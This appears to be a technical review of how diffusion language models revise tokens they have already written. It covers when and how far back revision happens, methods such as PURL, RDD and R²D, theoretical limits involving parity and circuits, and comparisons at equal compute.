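*Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Sahoo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a third large system that uses random tokens, built by adding a small set of diffusion weights to an ordinary left-to-right language model. The diffusion weights turn a block of random tokens into a draft. The original weights then check the draft and reject tokens so that the output has the same distribution as ordinary left-to-right writing. The quality of the text therefore does not depend on how well the diffusion weights correct themselves. The paper's 8-billion-parameter model, Uno, is up to three times as fast as the left-to-right model alone, and it beat Gemma Diffusion on every test they ran of tool use, coding and reasoning over long texts.

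## When in the process to revise, and how far back

Uniform-noise models can change any token at any step, but a change may come too early or too late to help. DiffusionGemma can correct an answer it drafted before its reasoning, but it doesn't always. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes cases where the answer and the words around it settled before the reasoning was finished, after which the answer was hard to change. The paper suggests that the model can correct itself only if its prediction of the answer stays uncertain until the reasoning is complete.

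### PURL: one pass to write and edit

The most direct experiments on timing come from Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?*. Their method, PURL (Planned Unmasking-and-Revision Joint Learning), adds two small modules called planners to a masked diffusion model. One planner scores masked positions and the other scores visible ones. Each step takes a single forward pass:

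1. The unmask planner picks the K masked positions with the highest scores.
2. The edit planner picks a few visible positions, within a limit per step and a limit for the whole answer.
3. The denoiser predicts a token for each chosen position, and the sampler writes all of these tokens at once.

PURL overwrites tokens and never remasks them. If the denoiser predicts the token that is already there, the text stays the same. The probability of a whole step is a product of three parts:

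p(positions to edit) · p(positions to unmask) · p(tokens written).

Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, and PURL has one training loss for each part.

Training starts from a partly masked text in which every visible token is correct. The visible positions are ones the model itself would have filled first, so the text resembles what the sampler will meet. A first pass proposes wrong but likely tokens for a few visible positions. PURL writes these into the text and computes the losses from a second pass. Suppose "She sells (mask)" becomes "She sell (mask)", and the hidden word is "apples":

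- The edit loss trains the edit planner to output 1 for "sell" and 0 for "She".
- The unmask loss trains the unmask planner to choose the masked positions where the denoiser most clearly prefers the original token to any other.
- The token loss trains the denoiser to predict "apples" at the mask, "sells" in place of "sell", and "She" where "She" already stands.

The token loss is

w_M · CE(masked) + w_N · CE(wrong) + w_C · CE(correct),

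where CE is the average of −log p(original token) over a group of positions and the weights w balance the groups. The last term is the retention loss, which teaches the denoiser to keep correct tokens.

The model generates its wrong tokens while the correct ones are still visible, so they are plausible alternatives. However, they may differ from the mistakes the model makes when most of the text is blank, which are the mistakes BackPlay's training imitates.

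### Starting to edit late

For most of their analysis, Zheng and colleagues used a model with 125 million parameters that answers GSM8K questions by writing short Python programs. An answer counts as correct if the program runs and returns the right number. They varied how full the answer had to be before the sampler could edit:

| Editing allowed | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never | 19.0% |
| Always | 26.5% |
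| From 60% filled | 28.4% |
| From 90% filled | 30.6% |

Most of the gain comes from allowing edits. Starting them only when the answer is 90% filled in raises the score by another 4.1 points compared with allowing them throughout.

The 90% mark is earlier than it sounds because the filled share includes the padding after the end of the program. In a separate analysis, the model typically wrote the padding about halfway through the run and the working code after about 93% of the steps. At 60% filled, the answer therefore contains padding and a restatement of the problem but hardly any code to check a token against. The best point to start revising probably depends on when the relevant text appears, so 90% may not suit answers with less padding.

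Starting revision later also means fewer edits. In a separate diagnostic, moving the start from 60% to 90% reduced token changes from 4.47 to 2.13 per answer, with the same number of forward passes. The totals were 134 and 64 changes, which implies a sample of only about 30 answers.

Early edits also affect more of the text. Compared with no editing, starting early changed 2.03% of the final tokens, mostly at positions it had never edited, because later predictions depended on the edited tokens. Starting late changed 0.49%, mostly at the edited positions. The two comparisons used different rules for choosing edits, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

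Timing also matters in training. Zheng and colleagues kept the sampler fixed and varied how full a training text had to be before they inserted errors in it. Accuracy was 12.5% with no restriction, 15.9% with an early start, 23.5% with an intermediate one and 30.6% with a late one. The sampler reached 19.0% without editing, which is higher than the results with no restriction or an early start. A nearly empty text often contains no evidence that a plausible token is wrong, so training on errors there probably teaches the model to make unjustified changes.

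In models that learn from random tokens, the noise schedule affects when they revise tokens. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that SCDD corrects more tokens early in generation when its training puts the largest share of random tokens closer to the fully noised end.

### Learning to keep correct tokens

Removing the retention loss hurts PURL more than any other change. With eight tokens per step, accuracy falls from 44.05% to 7.51%, while the number of token changes per answer rises only from 1.27 to 2.31. Without this loss, the denoiser learns about visible tokens only from the planted errors. If the edit planner then picks a correct token by mistake, the denoiser is likely to replace it, and one wrong token can break a program. Corrective training that ignored correct tokens worked well in Zhang, Peng and colleagues' experiments, but their sampler remasked doubtful tokens instead of overwriting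 them.

PURL changes few tokens. Across 1,037 answers generated with editing on, 98.7% of the tokens before the end of the text never changed after the sampler first wrote them, and 31% of the answers had no changes there. Edits were about four times as frequent in the working code and return statements as in the function's first line and description.

A single edit can determine whether an answer is right. In a problem about selling duck eggs, the program computed the correct revenue, 18, and stored it in the variable "result". But the model had written an end-of-text token right after "return", so the function would have returned nothing. PURL overwrote that token and completed the line as "return result".

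### How much of PURL's gain comes from revision

To isolate the effect of editing, Zheng and colleagues tested one trained model with editing on and off. They ran this comparison with two methods of choosing which masks to fill: the learned planner, and a simple rule that prefers positions where the top token has the largest lead over the second.

| Tokens per step | Order of filling | Editing off | Editing on | 95% interval for the gain | Changes per answer |
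|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Largest lead | 28.8% | 35.3% | 1.2 to 11.1 points | 1.44 |
| 8 | Learned | 32.9% | 43.5% | 4.6 to 14.2 points | 1.17 |
| 16 | Largest lead | 21.6% | 27.6% | 2.2 to 11.0 points | 2.07 |
| 16 | Learned | 20.1% | 29.0% | 5.7 to 14.9 points | 1.99 |

Editing adds 6.0 to 10.6 points without adding forward passes (each answer takes about 60 in the first two rows and 30 in the others). This is good evidence that revision helps this small model when it writes many tokens at once. Order alone can't account for the gains, because with editing off, the learned order is 4.1 points better than the simple rule at eight tokens per step but 1.5 points worse at 16.

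At one token per step, however, PURL scores 54.97%, compared with 42.17% for a version without the learned order, but averages 0.00 changes per answer, so the gain does not come from revision. The learned order seems to provide most of the gain, but the correction training also matters. Leaving out the planted errors lowers the score to 46.02%, and keeping them but dropping the loss on wrong tokens lowers it to 43.14%. As with ProSeCo, learning to correct errors apparently makes the model better at filling masks.

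Removing the edit planner lowers accuracy at one token per step to 36.24%. This is hard to explain, because the full model makes practically no edits at that setting and the planners' losses do not train the main network. The two planners share a layer, so training one may help the other. Some of the differences between versions may also be chance, since each version was trained separately.

The same doubt applies to PURL's results with large models, which were all obtained with one token per step. LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K rose to 81.71%, compared with 77.44% for the best model without editing, and Dream's score on HumanEval+ rose from 56.41% to 60.20%. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many tokens these models changed, so the gains may have little to do with revision. On Sudoku, PURL's advantage is much larger with 32 tokens per step, where it solves 71.60% of puzzles and the best alternative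 solves 57.35%, than with one token per step, where the figures are 98.30% and 98.06%.

### Revising a finished draft

Some methods start revising only when no masks remain. *Finish First, Perfect Later* (2025) completes the text, then repeatedly remasks some of the tokens and predicts them from the rest. The paper argues that this needs no extra training because it resembles the original training task, although the visible tokens in a draft, unlike those in training, may be wrong. *Edit-Based Refinement for Parallel Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) instead trains a model to replace, delete and insert tokens in its own complete drafts.

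A finished draft provides the most context for choosing a replacement, but it can make errors harder to find. *Diffusion In Diffusion* (2026) writes a draft in small blocks and then revises it over a window of 1,024 tokens. It compares three ways of choosing which tokens to remask: at random, by the model's confidence in the finished text, and by the confidence recorded while writing. Only the last improved on the draft's generative perplexity of 27.36, and the other two made it worse. The paper attributes this to the model becoming overconfident about its errors once the text around them is complete.

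This is a point in favour of recorded probabilities, although they tend to go out of date. It is also compatible with PURL's results, because PURL finds errors with a separately trained planner, not the denoiser's confidence. ReMDM's switch and loop schedules also delay remasking, but they reopen tokens while part of the text is still masked.

### What frozen blocks prevent

Most large diffusion models write in blocks and treat each finished block as final, which limits how far back a revision can reach. Zheng and colleagues tried PURL with and without blocks and found that it did slightly worse with them. They suspect that blocks leave the planners too little choice of where to write and edit.

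The problem is worst near the end of a block, where the model writes tokens with almost no text to their right. *Beyond Block Boundaries* measures this in LLaDA2.1-mini, which uses blocks of 32 tokens, by comparing its predictions with and without the later text. On competition mathematics, the later text changed the predictions 61 times as much in the last quarter of a block as in the first. In one program, an expression needed brackets because an exponent followed it, but the exponent fell in the next block. By the time the model wrote the exponent, it could no longer add the brackets.

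The paper's remedy, multi-block editing, reopens the previous block once the current one is complete. It replaces the model's usual overwriting passes on each finished block with at most five passes over both blocks together, in which only tokens in the earlier block can change. Without further training, looking back one block helps, but going further does harm:

| Blocks in the window | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
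|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard) | 80.49% | 73.28% |
| 2 | 82.93% | 74.34% |
| 3 | 79.26% | 73.55% |
| 4 | 76.83% | 72.88% |

The likely reason is that the model never learned to process several blocks with attention in both directions. After training on wider windows, it could use up to four blocks. It then averaged 64.24 over twelve benchmarks with multi-block editing, compared with 62.10 without it. More than a third of that difference comes from three extra problems solved on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. In speed tests on four benchmarks, the method ran at 87% to 97% of the standard speed.

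### Why reaching further back costs more

Blocks are final partly so that the system can reuse the stored keys and values of finished tokens. In a model with bidirectional attention, these keys and values depend on the whole text, so changing one token can make all of them out of date.

He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Archer*, keep every answer token open to revision and store results only for the prompt, whose tokens never change. They refresh these results whenever enough of the answer has changed. With P prompt tokens and G answer tokens, a pass that reuses the stored results takes about G / (P + G) as much compute as a full pass, or 46% for 300 prompt tokens and 256 answer tokens. The saving is small when the prompt is short and the answer is long.

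On programming tasks with LLaDA, Archer was 2.57 times as fast as ordinary decoding, while Saber, which also revises but stores nothing, was 1.65 times as fast. Fast-dLLM's parallel decoding, which never revises, was 4.84 times as fast, so unrestricted revision was still considerably slower than decoding without revision in parallel. Fast-dLLM's average score was 31.12%, compared with 33.63% for Archer.

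Revision can also save time at block boundaries. *Blurring the Block Boundaries* (Mann, Fhima and colleagues, 2026) lets the model start a block before it has finished the previous one. The new block may contain errors because it depends on unsettled text, but the model can correct them after the previous block is final. This made DiffusionGemma and two LLaDA2.1 models 11.5% to 14.5% faster and changed average accuracy by less than one point. But the earlier block never uses the later one, so the method doesn't help with tokens that need context from their right.

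### Reversible Diffusion Decoding

Multi-block editing looks back after every block. Reversible Diffusion Decoding (RDD), which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Diffusion Decoding for Diffusion Language Models*, introduced for LLaDA and Dream, goes back only when generation stalls. It builds on a version of Fast-dLLM whose threshold depends on the number m of masks left in the block:

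τ = 1 − f / (m + 1).

With f = 1, the threshold is 0.9 when nine masks remain and 0.5 when one remains. Generation has stalled if masks remain but no prediction exceeds the threshold. Fast-dLLM then writes the most confident token anyway. RDD instead does the following:

1. It goes back to the start of the previous block and discards the stored results from that point on. Results for earlier blocks remain usable.
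2. It remasks each token of the previous block with probability 1 − p, where p is the model's confidence in that token. A token with p = 0.95 has a 5% chance of being reopened, and one with p = 0.4 has a 60% chance.
3. It merges the two blocks and fills their masks together.

By default, RDD allows one such rollback. If generation stalls again, or if there is no earlier block, RDD writes the most confident token, as Fast-dLLM does. This guarantees that the process ends, much like a limit on repeated remasking in WINO.

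A second version uses a looser threshold until generation stalls and a stricter one after a rollback. These are the average scores on two mathematics and two programming benchmarks, with blocks of 32 tokens and speed in tokens per second:

| Method | Dream: score | Dream: speed | LLaDA: score | LLaDA: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 55.88 | 11.2 | 49.72 | 8.8 |
| Fast-dLLM | 53.62 | 54.6 | 44.87 | 55.4 |
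| RDD | 55.33 | 48.1 | 48.28 | 41.0 |
| RDD, looser threshold | 54.87 | 51.3 | 45.75 | 46.8 |

RDD recovers most of the accuracy that Fast-dLLM loses, but it runs 12% slower with Dream and 26% slower with LLaDA. One exception is HumanEval, where LLaDA scores 39.63% with ordinary decoding, 32.32% with Fast-dLLM and 34.15% with RDD, and the looser threshold lowers the score to 30.49%.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute stalls to poor choices in earlier blocks. In one example, they switched methods after 64 tokens. Average confidence in the remaining tokens was 0.89 when RDD wrote the beginning and Fast-dLLM continued, and 0.87 when the order was reversed. The difference is small, and a continuation with high confidence can still be wrong.

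Their count of stalls also gives this explanation little support. On 200 GSM8K questions with Dream, 58.6% of Fast-dLLM's passes stalled and ended in a forced choice, which is too common for a stall to be a reliable sign of an earlier error. A stall may instead mean that there are several good ways to continue. With RDD the share fell to 54.9%, but only because the total number of passes rose by 18%, while the number of forced choices rose from 8,497 to 9,390. Accuracy rose from 75% to 77%, or four more correct answers, and some of that gain may come from the additional passes.

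## What theory says revision can and cannot do

Experiments often can't separate the effect of revision from the effect of the extra passes it takes. Theoretical work can hold the number of passes fixed and compare what a model can produce with and without revision. The results apply to idealised models and depend heavily on the assumptions.

### Revision as working memory

*Diffusion Language Models are Provably Optimal Parallel Samplers* (Jiang, Haghtalab and Chen, 2026) compares diffusion models with Boolean circuits, which are layered networks of logic gates. Each gate computes one bit from bits in the layer before it. Some of the inputs are random, so a circuit can generate random sequences. A circuit's depth is its number of layers, which is also the number of steps that must run in sequence. Its width is the number of gates in its largest layer, which is also the number of bits it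 must store at once.

The diffusion model in these proofs can write intermediate tokens before its answer, as language models do when they reason in writing. A single pass can do only a small, fixed number of sequential steps, so the model can evaluate a circuit one layer per pass, writing all of that layer's results in parallel. It needs about as many passes as the circuit has layers, which is the fewest possible. An autoregressive model writes one result at a time, so its number of passes grows with the number of gates in the circuit.

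Without revision, the model has to keep every intermediate result, even after it has used it for the last time. With remasking, it can work with two regions of text. It writes the results of the next layer into the empty region, clears the other one, and swaps their roles. With overwriting, one region is enough. A few more positions hold a counter, because the pattern of masks no longer shows how far the computation has got. For a circuit with 100 layers of 1,000 gates each, the requirements are:

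| Model | Passes | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | around 100,000 | around 100,000 |
| Diffusion without revision | 100 | 100,000 |
| Diffusion with remasking | 101 | 2,014 |
| Diffusion with overwriting | 101 | 1,007 |

Fewer passes don't always mean less time. As Jiang and colleagues point out, a diffusion pass is as fast as an autoregressive one only if the hardware can process all positions in parallel. The theorems show only that a suitable network exists, and training may not find it.

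### A distribution that needs revision

Jiang and colleagues also prove that a model without revision cannot generate some distributions in a fixed number of passes. Their example extends "She sells / They sell" to longer sequences. If 0 stands for "She" and "sells" and 1 stands for "They" and "sell", the two correct phrases are 00 and 11, the two-bit strings with an even number of ones. For n bits, the task is to generate all strings with an even number of ones, each with the same probability. Any n − 1 of the bits behave like independent coin flips, but together they determine the remaining bit.

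A model that can overwrite tokens needs only two passes, however long the string is:

1. It writes a coin flip at every position except the last, where it writes 0.
2. It keeps the first bit. It replaces every other bit with 1 if the old bit differs from the old bit on its left, and with 0 if the two are the same.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first pass | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
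| After the second pass | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The ones in the second row mark where the first row, with an extra 0 in front, switches between 0 and 1. A string that starts and ends with 0 has to switch an even number of times, so the number of ones is always even. Different coin flips give different results, so all strings with an even number of ones are equally likely. Remasking also works in a fixed number of passes, but it needs more because the model has to clear a position before rewriting it.

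A model without revision has trouble in the last pass. If it fills two or more masks in that pass, it draws their bits independently and can't make them match, as with "She sell". If only one mask is left, it has to work out whether the other n − 1 bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The proof assumes networks that correspond to circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers. Researchers have known since the 1980s that such circuits can't solve this problem for long strings.

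The full proof also has to exclude cleverer ways of spreading the work over several passes. Suppose the first pass leaves m masks. The rest of the run can then serve as a test for even strings. Put any string into the positions that are already filled, and let the model finish. If the m new bits are all 0, the string must be even, and otherwise the test makes a random guess. It gives the right answer with probability

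1/2 + 1/2^(m+1).

A 2014 theorem by Johan Håstad shows that these circuits can do only a tiny bit better than chance. So m has to be large, at least √n for long strings. The same argument applies to the next pass. A million-bit string would have at least 1,000 masks left after one pass and about 32 after two. For any fixed number of passes, some strings are too long for the model to finish.

This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the model has no space beyond the n positions of the answer. With n more positions for notes, a model without revision could write the coin flips there in the first pass and the answer in the second, so revision mainly saves memory in this example too.

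The second assumption is that the network can't count. Jiang and colleagues justify it by pointing out that transformers with fixed numerical precision can't. If the precision can grow slowly with the length of the text, transformers can match circuits that count. Such a network could write n − 1 coin flips in one pass and the correct last bit in the next.

### Counting revised tokens

Jiang and colleagues limit the number of passes but let the model revise any number of tokens in each. Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs*, also limit the total number of revisions. Their task divides n bits into n^0.99 blocks, each of which must contain an even number of ones. They prove that a diffusion model with a fixed number of passes can't closely approximate the right distribution if it can write only n^0.9 reasoning tokens and revise tokens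 only n^0.9 times in total.

The two results are compatible because the two-pass method above computes a new value for almost every position, which would exceed this budget. With far fewer revisions than blocks, the model has to complete most blocks without revising them. If it completes a block by writing several bits at once, it has to coordinate independent draws, and the reasoning tokens can help with only a limited number of blocks. If it completes a block by writing a single bit, it again has to distinguish odd from even.

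The exponents describe what happens as n grows and have little to do with texts of realistic length. Each block has n^0.01 bits, so n would have to be 10^100 for a block to have ten bits. Other exponents would also work, but Arunachalam and colleagues stress that their result is purely theoretical and that the task may be easy for a model with a reasonable amount of written reasoning. The result still matters for interpreting the earlier theorem, in which the extra power comes from rewriting most of the text, whereas a sampler such as PURL changes only one or two tokens per answer.

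### Convergence with an imperfect denoiser

In these proofs, the model revises tokens because they are no longer needed, not because they are wrong. Explaining error correction requires a different theory, in which the denoiser makes mistakes.

Zhou and colleagues, who criticised ReMDM's guarantee for assuming a perfect denoiser, describe generation as a series of complete texts. In each round, the sampler hides a random share of the tokens and the denoiser refills them. They measure how far the distribution of the sampler's texts is from that of real texts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. After one round,

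new distance ≤ ρ · old distance + ε.

The factor ρ is the fraction of the old distance that remains after masking. It is 0 if the sampler masks every token and 1 if it masks none. The term ε is the error the denoiser makes when it refills the masks, including the error from drawing several tokens independently. It usually grows with the number of masked tokens, because the denoiser has less context.

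"She sells / They sell" illustrates the two terms. Suppose the denoiser is perfect and the sampler starts with all four combinations of the words equally often, so its distance from the correct distribution is 1 bit. If the sampler hides both words, ρ is 0 but ε is 1 bit, so the distance stays at 1 bit. If it hides one word at random, the visible word determines the hidden one, so ε is 0. ρ is also 0, because each single word is as common in the sampler's phrases as in the correct ones, so one round removes every error.

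Longer texts usually involve a trade-off. If ρ and ε stayed the same in every round, the distance would settle at or below

ε / (1 − ρ).

With many hidden tokens, ρ might be 0.5 and ε 0.3, which gives a floor of 0.6. With few hidden tokens, ρ might be 0.9 and ε 0.02. The floor is then only 0.2, but the sampler approaches it slowly. Starting from a distance of 10, the bound develops as follows:

| Rounds | Many hidden | Few hidden | Many for 5 rounds, then few |
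|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 5.99 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 1.39 | 0.34 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

It is therefore best to hide many tokens at first and fewer later. In reality, ρ depends on the current distribution and changes from round to round. The inequality covers a single round and doesn't prove that a whole run converges.

### R²D and its matching training

Zhou and colleagues' sampler, Random Remask-Denoise (R²D), starts with all tokens masked and lowers the masked fraction in small steps. At each level, it repeatedly fills every mask with the most probable token and then masks a new random selection. It moves to the next level when the completed text stops changing or after M extra rounds. ReMDM instead follows a schedule fixed in advance.

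They also propose Trajectory Correction Training (TCT), which trains the denoiser on its own errors. The model fills in a masked text step by step, keeping its most confident predictions even when they are wrong. At each step, it learns to predict the original token at every position, masked or visible. SCOPE trains on similar errors, but only from a single filling-in step.

The main tests use networks with 6.8 million parameters. The Sudoku puzzles are hard ones, on which a conventional solver has to backtrack more than ten times. In the other task, 3-SAT, the model has to set 20 variables to true or false so that they satisfy 91 conditions, each involving three variables. The table gives the share of correct solutions and the average number of passes:

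| Training | Sampler | Sudoku | Passes | 3-SAT | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No revision | 48.7% | 81 | 90.6% | 20 |
| Ordinary | ReMDM | 54.7% | 20,737 | 93.5% | 641 |
| Ordinary | R²D, smallest budget | 19.7% | 162 | 86.0% | 40 |
| Ordinary | R²D, full budget | 93.5% | 4,607 | 98.5% | 336 |
| TCT | No revision | 51.2% | 81 | 79.7% | 20 |
| TCT | ReMDM | 92.3% | 20,737 | 96.5% | 641 |
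| TCT | R²D, full budget | 97.5% | 5,742 | 99.3% | 343 |

Zhou and colleagues emphasise that R²D's results rise from 19.7% to 93.5% on Sudoku and from 86.0% to 98.5% on 3-SAT when it has a large budget instead of a small one. The same network without revision solves 48.7% of the Sudokus, so revision with the large budget adds about 45 points and takes 57 times as many passes. With the smallest budget, R²D does worse than no revision, probably because it keeps tokens at random and has too few rounds to correct the bad ones.

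The comparison with ReMDM on the ordinary network isn't quite fair, because ReMDM drew tokens at random while R²D took the most probable ones. On the TCT network, both took the most probable tokens, and R²D led by only 5.2 points on Sudoku and 2.8 on 3-SAT. Taking the most probable tokens also departs from R²D's theory, which assumes random draws. When R²D drew tokens at random on the TCT network, it solved 87.1% of the Sudokus instead of 97.5%.

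Choosing the hidden positions at random was essential. With the TCT network, raising the budget 16-fold increased Sudoku accuracy from 65.8% to 97.5% when positions were random, but only from 68.7% to 69.6% when the sampler hid the least confident tokens. Unlike a rule based on confidence, random remasking eventually reaches confident errors too.

Remasking also affects correct tokens, so the sampler's stopping point matters. Without the rule for moving on once the text is stable, R²D used nearly four times as many passes and solved only 93.3% of the Sudokus. Zhou and colleagues explain that further remasking can lead the sampler away from a stable solution.

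### Why local constraints help

Each rule in Sudoku involves nine cells, and each condition in 3-SAT involves three variables. If eight cells in a Sudoku row are visible, the ninth is certain, even if much of the rest of the grid is hidden. The denoiser can therefore refill many cells with a small ε, and the sampler can hide enough of them to keep ρ low.

Strings with an even number of ones are the opposite extreme. If two or more bits are hidden, each hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the visible bits are. Zhou and colleagues point out that accuracy was higher on 3-SAT, where each constraint involves fewer variables, than on Sudoku. But 3-SAT was also much easier for the model without revision, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of constraint size.

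The gain is smaller on ordinary programming problems. With LLaDA2.1-mini and no further training, R²D scored 85.4% on HumanEval+, compared with 81.7% for ProSeCo's sampler and 71.6% for ReMDM. Bie and colleagues reported 82.9% for the model's quality mode, about four fewer programs out of 164 than R²D solved. Yao measured only 76.83% for the same mode, so differences in set-up can outweigh R²D's lead. R²D also averaged 757 passes and 6.6 minutes per program.

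### Errors that never quite disappear

Zhang, Yu and colleagues prove that, without a verifier, no finite number of remasking rounds can guarantee a correct distribution if every round has some chance of producing a combination of tokens that is impossible in real text. This is because the last round could still produce that combination.

Consider "She sells / They sell" again, with a perfect denoiser and half the phrases wrong at the start. This time, each round hides each word independently with probability t. If both words are hidden, half of the new phrases are wrong. If one is hidden, the result is right, and if neither is, the phrase stays as it was. The share of wrong phrases settles at t / (2(2 − t)):

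| Chance of hiding each word | Wrong after 10 rounds | Wrong in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 0.1 | 8.4% | 2.6% |
| 0.01 | 40.9% | 0.25% |

Hiding fewer words makes errors rarer in the long run but slows correction. If the sampler always hid exactly one word, as a Gibbs corrector does, a perfect denoiser would never write a wrong phrase, and the proof's assumption would not hold. A real denoiser gives wrong tokens some probability even when only one word is hidden, so random draws will occasionally produce an error.

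The result is less damaging than it sounds because of how Zhang, Yu and colleagues measure error. For each text the sampler writes, they divide the sampler's probability by the true probability and take the logarithm, then average the results. The measure is infinite if the sampler ever writes a text whose true probability is zero. If "She sell" is such a text, a sampler that writes it once in a billion phrases has the same infinite error as one that writes it once in four. The researchers acknowledge that remasking can make such errors rarer.

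Zhou and colleagues measure the divergence in the other direction, averaging over real texts, so their divergence can shrink while the other stays infinite. With 16.7% of phrases wrong, for example, theirs is about 0.26 bits, down from 1 bit at the start. The limit matters more for programs and puzzles, which have strict rules, than for prose, where few word sequences are impossible.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues generated blocks of eight bits in which one bit had to match the parity of the other seven. When the sampler drew all eight bits at once, close to half of the blocks broke this rule, even though the sampler used exact probabilities for each bit. The experiment didn't include remasking, so it doesn't show how many of these errors would remain after several rounds of it.

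Rejection sampling can remove the error completely. It draws a group of tokens, compares the group's true joint probability with the probability of drawing it, and rejects some draws so that the accepted ones have exactly the right distribution. This takes at least 2^C attempts on average, where C is the total correlation in bits. For "She sells / They sell", the minimum is two. Asadov and colleagues estimated a total correlation of 5.47 bits for four adjacent tokens in LLaDA with nothing written after them, so the minimum is about 44. Writing the four tokens one at a time avoids the error and takes only four passes.

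### What an external verifier adds

For some tasks, a separate program can check a finished answer, for example by testing whether a Sudoku grid follows the rules. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (Jeon, Vuong and Tao, 2026) uses such a verifier to guide remasking. The verifier gives each complete text a reward, such as 1 for a valid grid and 0 for an invalid one. The value of an incomplete text is the average reward of the model's possible completions. Since the exact value is rarely known, a second network or a simple rule estimates it.

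In its basic form, the sampler takes a random walk, writing or remasking one token at each step. For most incomplete texts, one version of the rule uses these weights:

- The weight for writing a token is the model's probability for the token times the estimated value of the text with it.
- The weight for remasking a token is the estimated value of the text without it.

The sampler is more likely to remask a token if removing it raises the estimated value. Another factor balances writing against remasking, because without it the walk can take exponentially long to converge.

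If the walk runs long enough, it produces each complete text with a probability proportional to the model's own probability for that text times its reward. Invalid texts have a reward of 0, so they never appear. This holds even if the estimates for incomplete texts are poor, as long as the final check is exact. Poor estimates only slow the walk down. If they are within a factor κ of the true values, the number of steps needed grows roughly like κ⁴n² for a text of n tokens. For 256 tokens, n² alone is 65,536. If a model instead generates complete answers and keeps the best one, the number of attempts needed can grow exponentially with length.

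The verifier removes invalid answers, but it doesn't correct how the model weights the valid ones. The method also needs a reliable check, which is rarely available for open-ended writing.

Jeon and colleagues tested their method on Sudoku and three design tasks, with a budget of up to 16 ordinary samples. The version with momentum tends to keep writing or keep remasking for several steps, which avoids switching back and forth. The figures are the percentages of outputs that met each task's target:

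| Sampler | Sudoku | Molecules | DNA | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 92.9 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| Best of 16 samples | 99.3 | 41.0 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| Guided writing, no remasking | 86.9 | 39.1 | 5.8 | 15.0 |
| VGB | 92.0 | 61.3 | 41.1 | 62.0 |
| VGB with momentum | 100.0 | 90.6 | 70.5 | 82.0 |

Adding remasking to guided writing helps on all four tasks, but only the version with momentum consistently beats the best of 16 samples. VGB without momentum also leaves 8% of the Sudokus unsolved. The theory rules out invalid grids only when the random walk completes them, and when the budget ran out, Jeon and colleagues let the ordinary sampler fill in the rest without guidance.

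Another experiment tested how much it helps to reopen tokens anywhere in the text. The task was to repair strings of brackets, some of which didn't match. An older version of the method writes from left to right and can remove only the most recent token, so to fix an early mistake it has to erase everything after it. It repaired 25.6% of the strings, while VGB repaired 99.4% in about 30 moves per string.

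## Does revision help at equal compute?

Revising tokens takes forward passes that a sampler could instead use to write fewer tokens at a time. A fair test of revision therefore compares samplers with and without it at the same compute. The papers on WINO and COVER mainly used baselines that write a fixed number of tokens per step, and they reported results at single settings. Frković and colleagues compared WINO, COVER and Saber with threshold decoding over a range of speeds. None of the three needs training. WINO and COVER check written tokens against the rest of the text, and Saber remasks tokens whose probability has dropped.

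### Three methods against threshold decoding

The tests used the instruction-tuned LLaDA and Dream, with 256-token answers to GSM8K, MATH-500, HumanEval and MBPP. The samplers always took the most probable token. Frković and colleagues varied the threshold for writing a token from 0.5 to 0.9 and plotted accuracy against the number of passes. Saber sets its own threshold, so they varied its limit on remasking instead. The table shows how far each method's best accuracy lies above or below that of threshold decoding at the same block length, in points, averaged over the four benchmarks:

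| Method | LLaDA, blocks of 32 | Dream, blocks of 32 | LLaDA, blocks of 128 | Dream, blocks of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WINO | +0.4 | +0.5 | +1.3 | +1.5 |
| COVER | −0.7 | +0.8 | +0.8 | −5.7 |

Saber did no better. With Dream, its average matched that of threshold decoding at block length 32, and at block length 128 it was slightly worse with both models. Saber was at a small disadvantage because its best result was picked from three settings, while the other methods' were picked from five.

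WINO's gains at block length 32 are too small to be strong evidence of an improvement. On HumanEval, the standard error of a score around 40% is almost 4 points. Gains from revision also vary between benchmarks. With LLaDA, COVER scored 1.1 points higher than threshold decoding on GSM8K but 1.8 points lower on MATH-500.

WINO is also at a disadvantage because its passes are slower. At the same threshold, WINO took up to 1.3 times as long as threshold decoding with blocks of 32, and up to 1.7 times as long with blocks of 128. On most benchmarks, all three methods needed more time than threshold decoding to reach their best accuracy.

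With blocks of 128, the main setting in Hong and colleagues' paper, WINO's largest gain with LLaDA was 3.6 points, on GSM8K. But WINO still did worse than threshold decoding with blocks of 32, both in best accuracy and at almost every time budget. With Dream and blocks of 128, COVER scored 10.4 points below threshold decoding on GSM8K and 4.9 points below it on HumanEval. Xiang and colleagues had tested Dream only with blocks of 32.

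### Long blocks create the errors that WINO repairs

Jazbec, Olausson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Unmasking Policies for Diffusion Language Models* why block length matters so much. When the whole answer is a single block, samplers that write the most confident tokens first can do worse than one that picks positions at random, and extra passes stop helping. This happens because LLaDA is overconfident about padding, so threshold decoding fills a long block roughly from right to left. WINO can undo some of the damage, but avoiding it with short blocks takes less compute.

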